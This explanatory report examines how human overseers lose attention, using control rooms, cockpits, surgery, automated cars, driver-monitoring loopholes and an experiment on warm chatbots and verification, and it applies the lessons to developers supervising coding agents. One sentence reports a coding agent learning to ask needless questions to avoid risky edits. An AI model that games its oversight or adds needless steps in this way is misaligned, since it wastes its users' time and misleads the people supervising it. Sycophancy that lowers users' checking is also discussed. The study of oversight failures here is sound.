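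For Chad, the answer depends on what the developer is supposed to be doing while the agent works. If the agent works in an isolated copy of the code and the developer will read every change before accepting it, there is little to oversee until the agent stops. A few minutes of TikTok do no harm during that time, but the developer may review the changes less carefully afterwards. If the developer is expected to stop the agent when it goes wrong, the videos distract from that job, and closing them when the agent finishes is too late to intervene.

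Gambling is harder to defend in either case. A bet gives the developer a reason to keep watching the gambling window instead of the agent, and Clad Labs earns advertising money from gambling sites, so its income may depend on people wanting to return to them. A podcast or spoken quiz that stopped whenever the agent asked for something would fill the same time and leave the developer free to read the log.

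## What do control rooms and cockpits show about attention on the job?

Regulators and employers in nuclear power and aviation mostly forbid the diversions that Chad IDE sells. They train and pay people to watch, and somebody may investigate when those people stop. Investigators rarely write up shifts when everyone stayed attentive, so their reports can show how trained people lose attention but not how often.

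### Asleep at Peach Bottom

In the 1980s, the Philadelphia Electric Company ran the Peach Bottom nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Its control-room operators had to know the state of the plant at all times, watch the instruments and act quickly if something changed. On March 24, 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a report that operators were sleeping on duty. A week later, it ordered the company to shut down the only reactor running.

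The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reports that for at least five months, one or more of the control-room staff had at times slept or neglected their duties, particularly on the 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift. Operators had also sometimes left the control room unattended, read material unrelated to the job or played video games, according to Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988).

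The investigators mostly blamed this on management rather than on a vigilance decrement over a long watch. The NRC found that managers at every level of the plant either knew what was happening or should have known. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* calls it a deliberate practice that managers tolerated. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) lists the four root causes that the company itself eventually named: poor leadership at the plant, delay in training replacement operators, an outdated station culture, and head office's slowness to see how serious the problems were.

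The games and magazines already broke the rules. In a 1981 circular, the NRC had told plants to prohibit radios, television, games, hobbies and unrelated reading in control rooms, and it repeated this in 1985. In June 1985, 21 months before the shutdown, one of its inspectors saw a Peach Bottom operator who seemed to be asleep.

The NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million for the company and fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 present or former operators, its first against individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. It kept the plant closed for two years. During the closure, the company replaced many of its managers, put a more senior manager on each shift and began promoting people on performance instead of seniority. It also planned a new shift rotation and less comfortable chairs, according to the Los Angeles Times'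 *The Nation* (1989). With so many changes at once, nobody can say which of them helped.

The NRC also began to allow inspections without advance notice to the company, according to *Nuclear Regulation*, a summary of a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Inspectors who announce their visits mostly see how operators behave when they expect an inspection.

### Northwest flight 188

On October 21, 2009, Northwest Airlines flight 188, an Airbus A320 flying from San Diego to Minneapolis, flew past its destination at 37,000 feet. Its two pilots were out of radio contact with air traffic control for about 77 minutes. They were supposed to stay in contact, follow the aircraft's progress on their displays and begin the descent on time. Both were rested, and both said they had stayed awake.

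The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* traces the silence to a small slip. A controller told the crew to change frequency, and the first officer read the new frequency back correctly. He probably dialled it in but never pressed the button to activate it. Around that time, the captain left for the toilet, a flight attendant came into the cockpit and dinner arrived. The captain might have noticed the slip if he had been there.

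After dinner, the pilots began talking about a confusing new system for bidding on work schedules. Both opened laptops, and the first officer showed the captain how the system worked. The captain later thought the conversation had lasted about 15 minutes.

The cockpit displays had all the information the pilots needed. The airline's dispatchers sent at least eight text messages, beginning at about 7:32 p.m. In the NTSB's simulation, such a message made a green alert flash for 30 seconds and then stay lit until someone acknowledged it. If the real display behaved the same way, the alert was on for about 40 minutes before the pilots called air traffic control at 8:12. The aircraft also displayed at least nine messages about its position as it neared Minneapolis. None of these alerts made a sound. The pilots realised something was wrong only when a flight attendant called to ask when they would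 land.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the Northwest jet's overflight was the crew's failure to monitor the radio, the instruments and the flight's progress after unrelated conversation and activities distracted them. By December the pilots had lost their licences and were appealing the decision, according to MPR News' *NTSB to release material from Northwest jet overflight* (2009).

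Having two pilots didn't help once both were absorbed in the same conversation. A second overseer adds little protection if the same thing is likely to distract both.

The controllers on the ground were slow to react too. Under their procedures, they were supposed to treat an aircraft as possibly suspicious after five minutes without contact, but almost half an hour passed before any of them identified the problem. They told investigators that airliners lost contact several times a shift and usually came back quickly. The NTSB thought this experience had probably made them complacent. They were right that any one silence was unlikely to be serious. But a hijacking would do so much harm that, under the checking rule, even a very small chance of one justifies a prompt report. A five-minute limit is useful because it doesn't depend on how worried the controller feels.

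### Too many alarms

A sound accompanying the dispatchers' messages would probably have alerted the pilots of flight 188. Delta, which was absorbing Northwest, planned to add one to certain messages. Limiting the sound to some messages makes sense because operators can also miss a warning when they receive too many.

On July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and about five hours later the refinery exploded. Pumps had kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was closed, until the liquid overflowed into the flare system, which wasn't designed for it. A pipe then broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons.

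The operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven needed to notice that liquid was entering a vessel and none was leaving. But the control system showed the outlet valve as open, and no screen gave an overview of the process that might have revealed the contradiction. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, concludes that failures of management, equipment and control systems combined to cause the accident, and that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, most of the 2,040 alarms had "high" priority, although many only gave information. Operators therefore could not use the priority to decide which alarms to read.

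Even a perfectly attentive operator would have seen a false valve reading, but with fewer alarms, the operators might have had time to ask where the liquid was going.

Alarm rates from other plants show how much operators have had to handle. HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, gives the figures for an unnamed petrochemical plant and for Longford, an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Honeywell's *Synopsis* of a conference on alarms gives those for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

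| Plant | Alarms | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Longford, normal day | 300–400 a day | About 4 minutes |
| Longford, during one incident | 8,500 | 5 seconds |
| Petrochemical plant | One a minute | 1 minute |
| Sizewell B, "alert" alarms only | 730 a day | 2 minutes |
| Sizewell B, with "information" alarms | 6,700 a day | 13 seconds |

If an operator needs 30 seconds to read an alarm and decide what to do, the alarms on a normal day at Longford would take one person about three hours. Keeping up during the incident would have taken six people doing nothing else. Investigators found that Longford's operators routinely ignored alarms, and HPOG comments that they had little choice.

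Sometimes a few bad alarms cause most of the interruptions. At the petrochemical plant, nine alarms produced 85% of the alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. Without those nine, the average gap between alarms would have grown from one minute to almost seven.

British regulators now expect companies to prevent this. HSE asks in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm be useful, have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. Embrey, a human reliability consultant, writes that sites where a major accident could happen must show that they designed their alarm systems properly and keep them under review. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, in an industry guide that HSE recommends, considers fewer than one alarm per operator every ten minutes a reasonable target for normal running.

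These standards rest on strong evidence that floods of alarms overwhelm people. There is less evidence about how many more faults operators catch once a plant meets the standards. A company can lower its alarm rate by deleting useful alarms as well as useless ones, so the rate alone doesn't measure safety. After Milford Haven, HSE also recommended that a plant's ultimate safety not depend on an operator responding to an alarm.

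### Anaesthetists who read during surgery

The middle of a routine operation can be as quiet as a night shift at a power station. Anaesthetists mostly watch the monitors for the hour or more before they wake the patient, and some also read.

Slagle and Weinger (2009), in *Effects of Intraoperative Reading on Vigilance and Workload during Anesthesia Care*, studied 172 operations at two teaching hospitals in San Diego. Observers recorded what the anaesthetists did and switched on a red light near the monitors at random intervals of 7 to 15 minutes. The anaesthetists had to signal when they noticed it. Nobody told the anaesthetists or the observers that the researchers were interested in reading.

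Anaesthetists read in 60 of the operations, for about a quarter of the quiet middle phase, and never while putting a patient to sleep or waking one up. They took an average of 27.9 seconds to notice the light while reading, 29.4 seconds at other times in the same operations, and 26.5 seconds in comparable operations where nobody read. The differences were not statistically significant.

The light test was probably sensitive enough to detect some lapses. In related research by Weinger and colleagues, anaesthetists who were teaching took significantly longer to notice such a light while putting patients to sleep and waking them, according to *Teaching anesthesia during surgery may be a distraction*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

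But the response times varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate effect, such as a 20% slowdown. At the average interval between lights, the anaesthetists would have had about 160 tests while reading. Even if each test were independent, the comparison with operations where nobody read would have a margin of error of roughly seven seconds either way. The result is still good evidence that reading didn't double the response time.

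The comparison is also flawed because the anaesthetists chose when to read, and they chose moments when they had less to do. They might notice a light sooner at such moments, so the equal response times could hide a delay caused by reading, which would only show up in a comparison with equally quiet moments without reading. But quiet moments could also be when a bored anaesthetist is least alert, in which case reading may have helped. Only an experiment that assigned people to read or not could settle this.

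Noticing a light is also different from noticing that a patient is getting worse. The light stayed on until someone saw it, and it needed no interpretation. Slagle and Weinger say the study wasn't large enough to compare harm to patients. Most of the anaesthetists were trainees, and they seemed to read mainly medical material, which may be less absorbing than a novel.

The anaesthetists kept checking their monitors during the periods when they read, which helps to explain the result. They spent less than half of these periods reading and watched the monitors for 14.6% of the time, almost the same as the 15.3% at other times. They made time to read by cutting back on record-keeping and conversation. Like the best of the distracted operators in the unmanned-vehicle experiment, they kept returning to the task. The pilots of flight 188 did not, perhaps because it is harder to break off a conversation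 than to stop reading.

### Bans, quiet phases and handovers

The NRC bans reading unrelated to the job at all times, while Slagle and Weinger argue that a complete ban on distractions in operating theatres would be unrealistic and might do harm. Aviation's compromise is the sterile cockpit rule, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted in 1981. It forbids airline crews to do anything unnecessary for safety during taxi, take-off and landing, and during other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. The accidents that led to the rule include the 1974 crash at Charlotte of Eastern Air Lines flight 212, whose crew had chatted about politics and used cars during the approach.

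The evidence for the rule therefore comes mainly from accident investigations. It also fits the experiments on interruptions, in which diversions did the most harm to people who were already busy. But the rule did not apply to the crew of flight 188, because they were cruising at 37,000 feet. Cruise is quiet, but crews still have small tasks such as changing radio frequency, and they can miss one without anything going wrong for an hour.

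The airline prohibited personal laptops in the cockpit, but the pilots used them anyway. In 2014, the FAA made it illegal for airline pilots to use laptops and phones for personal purposes on the flight deck. Flight 188 and Peach Bottom show that someone has to enforce such bans, and that managers may fail to. They don't show that the bans are useless, because nobody investigates the flights on which a ban kept the laptops shut.

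Handovers are another weak point. The NRC requires a formal handover at each change of shift, so that the new operators know the state of the plant. During flight 188, two Denver controllers went off duty within about six minutes of each other, and neither told their replacement that the aircraft hadn't checked in. Controllers used to pass a paper strip along with each flight. Some centres had replaced the strips with electronic transfers, and the NTSB found no national procedure for recording in the new system whether a pilot had made contact. When a manager in Denver saw that the flight's electronic record had moved to Minneapolis, he assumed that radio contact had resumed.

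There is less evidence on shift length. Peach Bottom's operators slept mostly at night, which suggests that the time of day mattered, but the company changed the shift rotation along with everything else, so the rotation's effect can't be isolated.

### AI assistants in control rooms

*NuHF Claw* (2026) describes an AI agent for nuclear control rooms that follows operators through a procedure, assesses them and offers support. The operator would still have to notice when its advice was wrong. Its developers tried it on a full simulator of a gas-cooled reactor with three graduate students, who carried out shutdown procedures. The students circled each intended action on a card before taking it and marked a cross afterwards. This required more of them than the logs that Bainbridge criticised, because they had to commit to each action in advance. A trial with three students can show that the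 system works in a simulator, but not whether it makes operators better or worse at monitoring a reactor.

Better measures of monitoring exist. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which 41 people, 33 of them licensed operators, worked in small teams on a simulated steam generator leak. To calibrate a model of operators' awareness, the researchers collected pupil-size data and alarm records, and scored the operators on "freeze probes", in which the simulation stops and the operators answer questions about the state of the plant. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) examines whether data on operators' behaviour can predict correct responses to alarms.

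Researchers could use the same methods to test an assistant. They would simulate the leak with and without it, have it give wrong advice in some runs, compare the operators' answers to the freeze probes, and count the wrong recommendations the operators followed. The probes alone wouldn't be enough, since an operator could know the plant's pressure and still accept a bad diagnosis.

### Licensed operators and ordinary users

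A developer who supervises a coding agent has some of the same problems as pilots and control room operators. Like the displays on flight 188, the agent's log may contain everything the developer needs but nothing that draws attention to it. Permission prompts can resemble the alarms at Milford Haven, where urgent and trivial messages had the same priority.

Airlines and power companies select their operators, train them in simulators and test them regularly, and a regulator can take away their licences. Most users of a coding agent have no training in supervising it and don't need a licence to use it. The captain of flight 188 had over 18,000 hours of experience. If licensed crews can miss an alert for 40 minutes, it is reasonable to worry that users of coding agents will miss alerts too, although a crew on a four-hour flight may also be more bored than a developer on a ten-minute task.

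Professionals also know more about what can go wrong. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an air traffic control room that uses AI, where controllers know how the system can fail and compare its predictions with flight strips and other instruments. Engineers can set an alarm at a reactor's maximum safe pressure because they know what it is. Nobody can set a similar limit for a program that does almost what the user asked. Developers also cannot easily tell which parts of an agent's run are low-risk, since a routine clean-up may include the command that deletes the wrong database.

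The comparison is also weak because no one designed the autopilot or the control panel to win the operators' approval or keep them entertained. The pilots brought their own laptops, and the video games at Peach Bottom weren't part of the reactor controls. These cases are therefore evidence about distraction and badly designed alerts, but they provide little evidence about whether overseers check a system less when it pleases them.

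The developer's job is easier in one respect. Milford Haven's operators had to respond to alarms while the plant kept running, but a developer can usually pause the agent and undo its changes, unless it has already sent an email, deleted the only copy of a file or changed a system that other people are using.

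## What happened when drivers were asked to supervise automated cars?

Carmakers rely on drivers to supervise partially automated cars. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver has to watch the road and take over if something goes wrong. A driver can't pause a car at 70 mph, and may have only a couple of seconds to correct its mistake. Anyone with an ordinary licence can use partial automation. Tesla's most advanced version is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Owners have driven over 6.5 billion miles with it, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, its safety case for European regulators.

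Unlike power companies, carmakers also have a reason to demand less of these overseers, who are their customers and may dislike frequent reminders to pay attention.

### A month with the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, and MIT's AgeLab ran two studies of drivers supervising partially automated cars. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes both. In one, 29 volunteers drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist feature kept the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers measured how often drivers ate, groomed themselves, used a phone or did something else that occupied their eyes and hands.

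Drivers were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it, whether they used the feature a lot or hardly at all. Volvo updated the software twice during the three-year study. People who drove before the attention reminders were updated became more distracted in the second half of their month. People who drove after that update did not, but they were distracted for more than 30% of their time with Pilot Assist throughout the month. The new reminders may have prevented a rise, or the improved steering may have made people relaxed from the start. IIHS can't tell which, partly because it had also begun recruiting only people who drove a lot on highways.

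Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. If they preferred to use it on quiet stretches of road, some of the extra distraction may have been due to the road conditions rather than the automation. The study also recorded distractions such as eating and checking phones, but didn't measure how often drivers missed hazards.

In the other study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Tesla's Autopilot monitored their attention only through the turning force they applied to the steering wheel. If it detected none for a short time, it showed a flashing light and a message. If the driver didn't respond, alarms followed, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

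The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of these cases, they already had a hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of those.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. In-car cameras showed that, around the time of each alert, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. A carmaker that tracked only escalations would have wrongly concluded that drivers were becoming more attentive. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore a reminder and how to silence it with a nudge. Cursor's coding agent similarly learned to ask needless questions instead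 of making risky edits.

This is good evidence that people can learn to satisfy a sensor without paying attention. It is weaker evidence of how much their attention fell, because the study had few drivers and the figures on looking away cover only the alerts and the ten seconds before and after each one. Lapses became shorter but more frequent, and IIHS says the effect on safety is hard to measure.

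### Better steering, less watching

Later research suggests that people watch less when the automation steers better. A 2025 study by Ian Reagan and colleagues, cited in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), found that drivers multitasked considerably more with a carmaker's later systems, which could steer for longer without a break, than with its earlier ones. In a 2024 study by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura, systems that shared the steering with the driver held the lane less precisely but kept drivers more engaged. A carmaker that tunes for smoothness could therefore unintentionally reduce drivers' attention.

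Drivers' beliefs also vary by brand. When IIHS surveyed owners of partly automated cars from three manufacturers, the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported doing more non-driving activities at the wheel. The NTSB attributes the gap to how carmakers designed their systems. But people who want a self-driving car may choose the brand that seems closest to offering one, which could also explain some of the gap.

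### The test car in Tempe

Professional overseers can lose attention in the same way. On the night of March 18, 2018, an experimental Uber car that was driving itself hit and killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a main road in Tempe, Arizona. A trained employee sat behind the wheel to intervene if needed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the employee's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip.

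The operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the phone, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up with about one second left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and react in time.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian, and it recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before it happened. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash, and to leave such emergencies to the operator. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's automatic braking to switch off in self-driving mode, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on and its sensors working perfectly.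 The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

Uber also supervised its operators poorly. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, in less than a year they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance a few months before the crash.

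The NTSB calls the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That is plausible, since she had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. But she set up the phone at the start of the trip, so her attention didn't simply fade during the drive. The report has no measure of how closely she watched the road on her early trips, and she may also have broken her employer's phone policy because it was seldom enforced. The show on her phone came from a separate app, so the case is evidence about distraction and lax management, not about a product tuned to please its overseer.

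When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person back in the car. It also installed a camera system that, when the driver looks away for several seconds, sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor.

### Fewer nags

Tesla now also monitors drivers with a camera. The car warns a driver who looks down at a phone for too long, according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. A driver who ignores the warning can lose FSD for that trip and receive a strike, and five strikes lead to a suspension.

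Tesla has faced pressure both to strengthen these reminders and to reduce them. Quartz reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, once ordered the company to explain an update that reduced or removed Autopilot's prompts to apply force to the wheel. In 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to make drivers pay more attention when using Autopilot. By August 2025, the company and its representatives were promising fewer reminders again. Tanya Topka, the head of defect investigations at NHTSA, wrote to Tesla about those promises and about a function that would recommend FSD to drivers who seemed drowsy. A drowsy driver may be safer with FSD than without it, but is also badly placed to supervise it.

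In November 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that the company almost felt comfortable letting people text at the wheel, "because that's really what people want to do". A month later, a user asked him about a new version of FSD that no longer showed a warning when they used their phone, according to the news site Storyboard18. Musk replied that it allowed texting "depending on context of surrounding traffic". Tesla still holds the driver responsible for watching the road at all times, and its Model Y manual tells drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot. Nearly every US state bans texting while driving.

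This is unusually direct evidence of a company relaxing a check on attention because its customers want it to. Musk also had a financial interest in FSD's popularity, since the targets in his pay package included ten million active FSD subscriptions (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*). Alexandra Mueller of IIHS told Rogelberg that encouraging texting would invalidate the existing safety assessments, because they assume the driver is watching. Nobody has published a comparison of drivers' attention before and after the change, so its effect is unknown.

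In February 2026, Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its California sales licence by dropping the Autopilot name in the state and clarifying that FSD needs supervision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026). In March, NHTSA escalated an investigation of 3.2 million cars over concerns that FSD may fail to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility. In Europe, Tesla asked for exemptions that would let the car omit reminders to hold the wheel as long as a camera can monitor the driver. It also wants the car to be allowed to start a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, even just after warning the driver for inattention.

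### Does a lower crash rate settle it?

Musk said Tesla would look closely at the safety statistics before allowing texting. In its European application, the company compares Teslas using FSD with Teslas driven manually with active safety features such as automatic braking. The rate of major collisions was 40–69% lower with FSD, depending on the type of road. If FSD caused that difference, it would prevent many injuries, even if drivers paid less attention.

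Tesla warns that the comparison isn't causal. The comparison separates types of road, but doesn't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. Drivers may switch Full Self-Driving on when conditions are easy.

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal also object that Tesla has compared its own airbag crashes with a broader category of crashes in federal data, and its fairly new cars with the much older average American car. Their June letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026) is based largely on a Reuters investigation. These are serious faults in Tesla's public claims, but they don't affect its comparison with manually driven Teslas.

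The senators' other objections could matter more. Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of impact, but NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers into danger and the driver takes control six seconds before impact, Tesla's count would leave out the crash. Severe crashes can also destroy the equipment that reports them. Carmakers can also miss crashes for other reasons. Ford learned of one fatal crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an internet forum.

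Even a perfectly measured crash rate would reflect the car and driver together. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its drivers miss 1% of them, causing one crash per million miles. An improved version makes one mistake every 50,000 miles, but its drivers miss 3%. Crashes fall to 0.6 per million miles, although drivers are three times as likely to miss a mistake. If fog then raises the improved car's mistake rate to one every 10,000 miles and its drivers still miss 3%, crashes rise to three per million miles.

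Tesla offers separate evidence that drivers pay attention. Of 513 million lane changes with FSD in North America, only 2.5% came within seven seconds after a driver-monitoring warning. But this figure depends on how strict the monitoring is, and it would fall if Tesla stopped warning drivers about phones, even if they texted more. Tesla also reports that in its European data, over 90% of drivers made at least one relevant safety check before a lane change. Those drivers were in Tesla's engineering vehicles, and a single look at the car's screen counted as a check.

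Redactions in federal records make it hard for outsiders to examine individual crashes, as Hill and Parkinson (2026) point out in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. Senators say Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds such details as confidential. Without those details, the public can't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or whether the system caused the crash.

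### What the camera can see

The NTSB described how camera monitoring works in its investigation of two fatal crashes in 2024. Both involved Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head, and software assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments or the central touchscreen. The software counts drivers as attentive only when they look at the windscreen. A driver who looks elsewhere for five seconds gets an alert. If the driver still doesn't look up, the alerts become more urgent and the car eventually brakes.

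A forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarts the five-second count. A driver could look at the touchscreen for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely, watching the road 4% of the time. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 530 feet between glances.

In San Antonio, Texas, a driver using BlueCruise hit a stationary car and killed its driver. In the five seconds before the crash, he looked at the touchscreen for four seconds, probably for directions to a charging station, and at the road for one. None of his glances at the road lasted more than 0.4 seconds. The monitoring software classified him as attentive throughout.

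In Philadelphia, a driver who had been drinking hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, killing two people. The car's driver-monitoring software recorded that she was looking towards the windscreen, but a photograph showed her holding something at the top of the steering wheel, probably a phone. When investigators asked another person in the same position to look at a phone there, the software classified him as looking at the road. It was also not designed to detect drunkenness or drowsiness.

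Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, sets a stricter standard for its top ratings:

| Behaviour | Ford's system in these cars | Euro NCAP's standard |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not added together | Detected when they total 10 seconds in 30 |
| Look at the road needed to restart the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated looks |
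| Phone at the top of the wheel | Can count as looking at the road | Detected as phone use |

The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, well over Euro NCAP's limit, so a better rule could have caught his behaviour with the same camera. But no rule about gaze will catch a driver who faces the road while thinking about something else, a problem that also appeared in the simulator studies of phone conversations.

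The NTSB asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road and detects whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone in front of it. It asked Ford to make similar changes to its new cars. David Shepardson of Reuters reported that Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and that NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending.

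### Do reminders make drivers attentive?

Reminders change what people do in the next few seconds. In the IIHS study, drivers responded to Tesla's initial alerts within about three seconds on average. A camera should be harder to satisfy than a steering sensor, because the driver at least has to look up. But the San Antonio driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and soon after the second he was looking mostly at the touchscreen again.

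Some drivers also seem to defeat the monitoring completely. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a September letter from Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi about 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the camera blocked or the driver wearing sunglasses or a hat. The videos suggest that such failures happen, but nobody can tell from them how often, because people don't film the thousands of drivers who are awake.

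Tesla reports 67% fewer fatigue events among drivers using FSD than among those driving themselves, and credits its driver monitoring. This is surprising, because supervising an automated car made people drowsy in simulators. Tesla's comparison with manual driving also doesn't isolate the effect of the monitoring. To measure that effect, a carmaker would have to give drivers the same automation but different reminders, and record how quickly they notice hazards as well as where they look.

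More evidence may soon come from Europe, where the European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. Researchers could compare crashes in otherwise similar cars with and without the warnings, but they would need to separate manual from automated driving. The warnings operate in both, and a driver who looks up sooner when steering may still supervise poorly when the car steers itself.

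## Do warm and agreeable assistants make people check less?

A chatbot can please its users by being friendly or by agreeing with them. Friendliness, which researchers call warmth, is a matter of style, so a warm assistant can still tell people that they are wrong. Agreeing with users affects the content of the answers, and it becomes sycophancy when it makes them less accurate. Either might make people feel less need to check an answer, but most experiments have measured something else, such as how much people trust the assistant or whether they reach the right answer.

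### A friendly chatbot that was wrong half the time

The most direct test is *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), in which 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer and a button that opened a web search. People could also use any other source, and they earned a small bonus for accuracy. Three of the chatbot's six answers were wrong.

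Some people used a neutral chatbot and others used a warm one. The warm chatbot gave the same answers in friendlier words, with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. A browser extension recorded the pages people visited. A test of how strongly people feel the need to check should hold the chatbot's faults constant and measure what people do, and this experiment did both.

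Warmth had no significant effect on whether people messaged the chatbot, consulted another AI tool or opened an ordinary website. Most people seemed to follow a habit, since 82 of them opened a website for all six questions and 63 never did. People who said they trusted chatbots were much less likely to open a website.

But when the chatbot was wrong, people were more likely to agree with the warm version. Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing (logistic regression coefficient 0.72, p = .030). For example, someone who would accept the neutral chatbot's wrong answer 40% of the time would accept the warm one's about 58% of the time. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, since the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.9 times the odds.

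People's accuracy on these questions did not fall significantly. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

### Did people look less, or judge differently?

These results suggest that warmth changed how people judged an answer more than whether they looked for evidence. The regression compared people who had opened the same number of pages, so the extra agreement did not come from opening fewer pages. People using the warm assistant may still have read those pages less carefully, which the extension could not detect.

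Warmth also raised agreement with the chatbot's right answers, by almost as much (0.66, p = .057). Yazan and colleagues emphasise the wrong answers because only that result was statistically significant. If rejecting an answer counts as flagging a fault, people with the warm chatbot seem to have caught fewer faults and raised fewer false alarms, which is what a stricter threshold for flagging would produce. If they had stopped checking, they should also have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and there is little sign of that.

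Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth affects whom people believe when sources conflict. They chose questions on which sources disagree, so people often still had to decide whom to believe after searching. When asked how they had decided, only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth, and four described it negatively. The researchers conclude that warmth mostly influences people without their noticing, though they did not test this directly.

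The experiment is weaker evidence that warmth leaves checking unchanged. People opened an ordinary website for about 55% of the questions. If that was the rate with the neutral chatbot, a rough conversion of the regression result puts the rate with the warm one between 38% and 63% (95% interval). Warmth could therefore have reduced these checks by almost a third without the experiment detecting it.

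The analysis may also have underestimated the effect of warmth on checking. Yazan and colleagues measured people's trust in chatbots after the task, then held trust constant when they estimated this effect. If the warm chatbot made people check less by making them trust chatbots more, this adjustment would have removed some of the effect. They could test this by rerunning the analysis without the trust scores.

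The result on agreement needs replicating too, because it was the only significant effect of warmth in nine regressions. The chatbots also differed only modestly in warmth, with people rating the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 and the warm one 5.7. Many people abandoned the survey when asked to install the extension. Those who stayed knew it was recording their browsing, which may have encouraged them to check.

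### References that people rarely open

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) suggests that people rarely check the references AI systems give them. Twelve students used nine systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and judged whether the answers were accurate. They hovered over or clicked the references less than 25% of the time with every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references.

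The students were satisfied with the answers even though they mostly hadn't opened the sources. But the researchers did not vary the systems' tone, so the study can't show that friendliness caused the low rate of checking. Some answers, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, may also have been easy to judge from memory.

Counting clicks on references also misses other kinds of checking. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment consulted at least one outside page for about 62% of the questions, but they preferred to search for themselves, and the chatbot's own links made up only 1% of the ordinary websites they visited.

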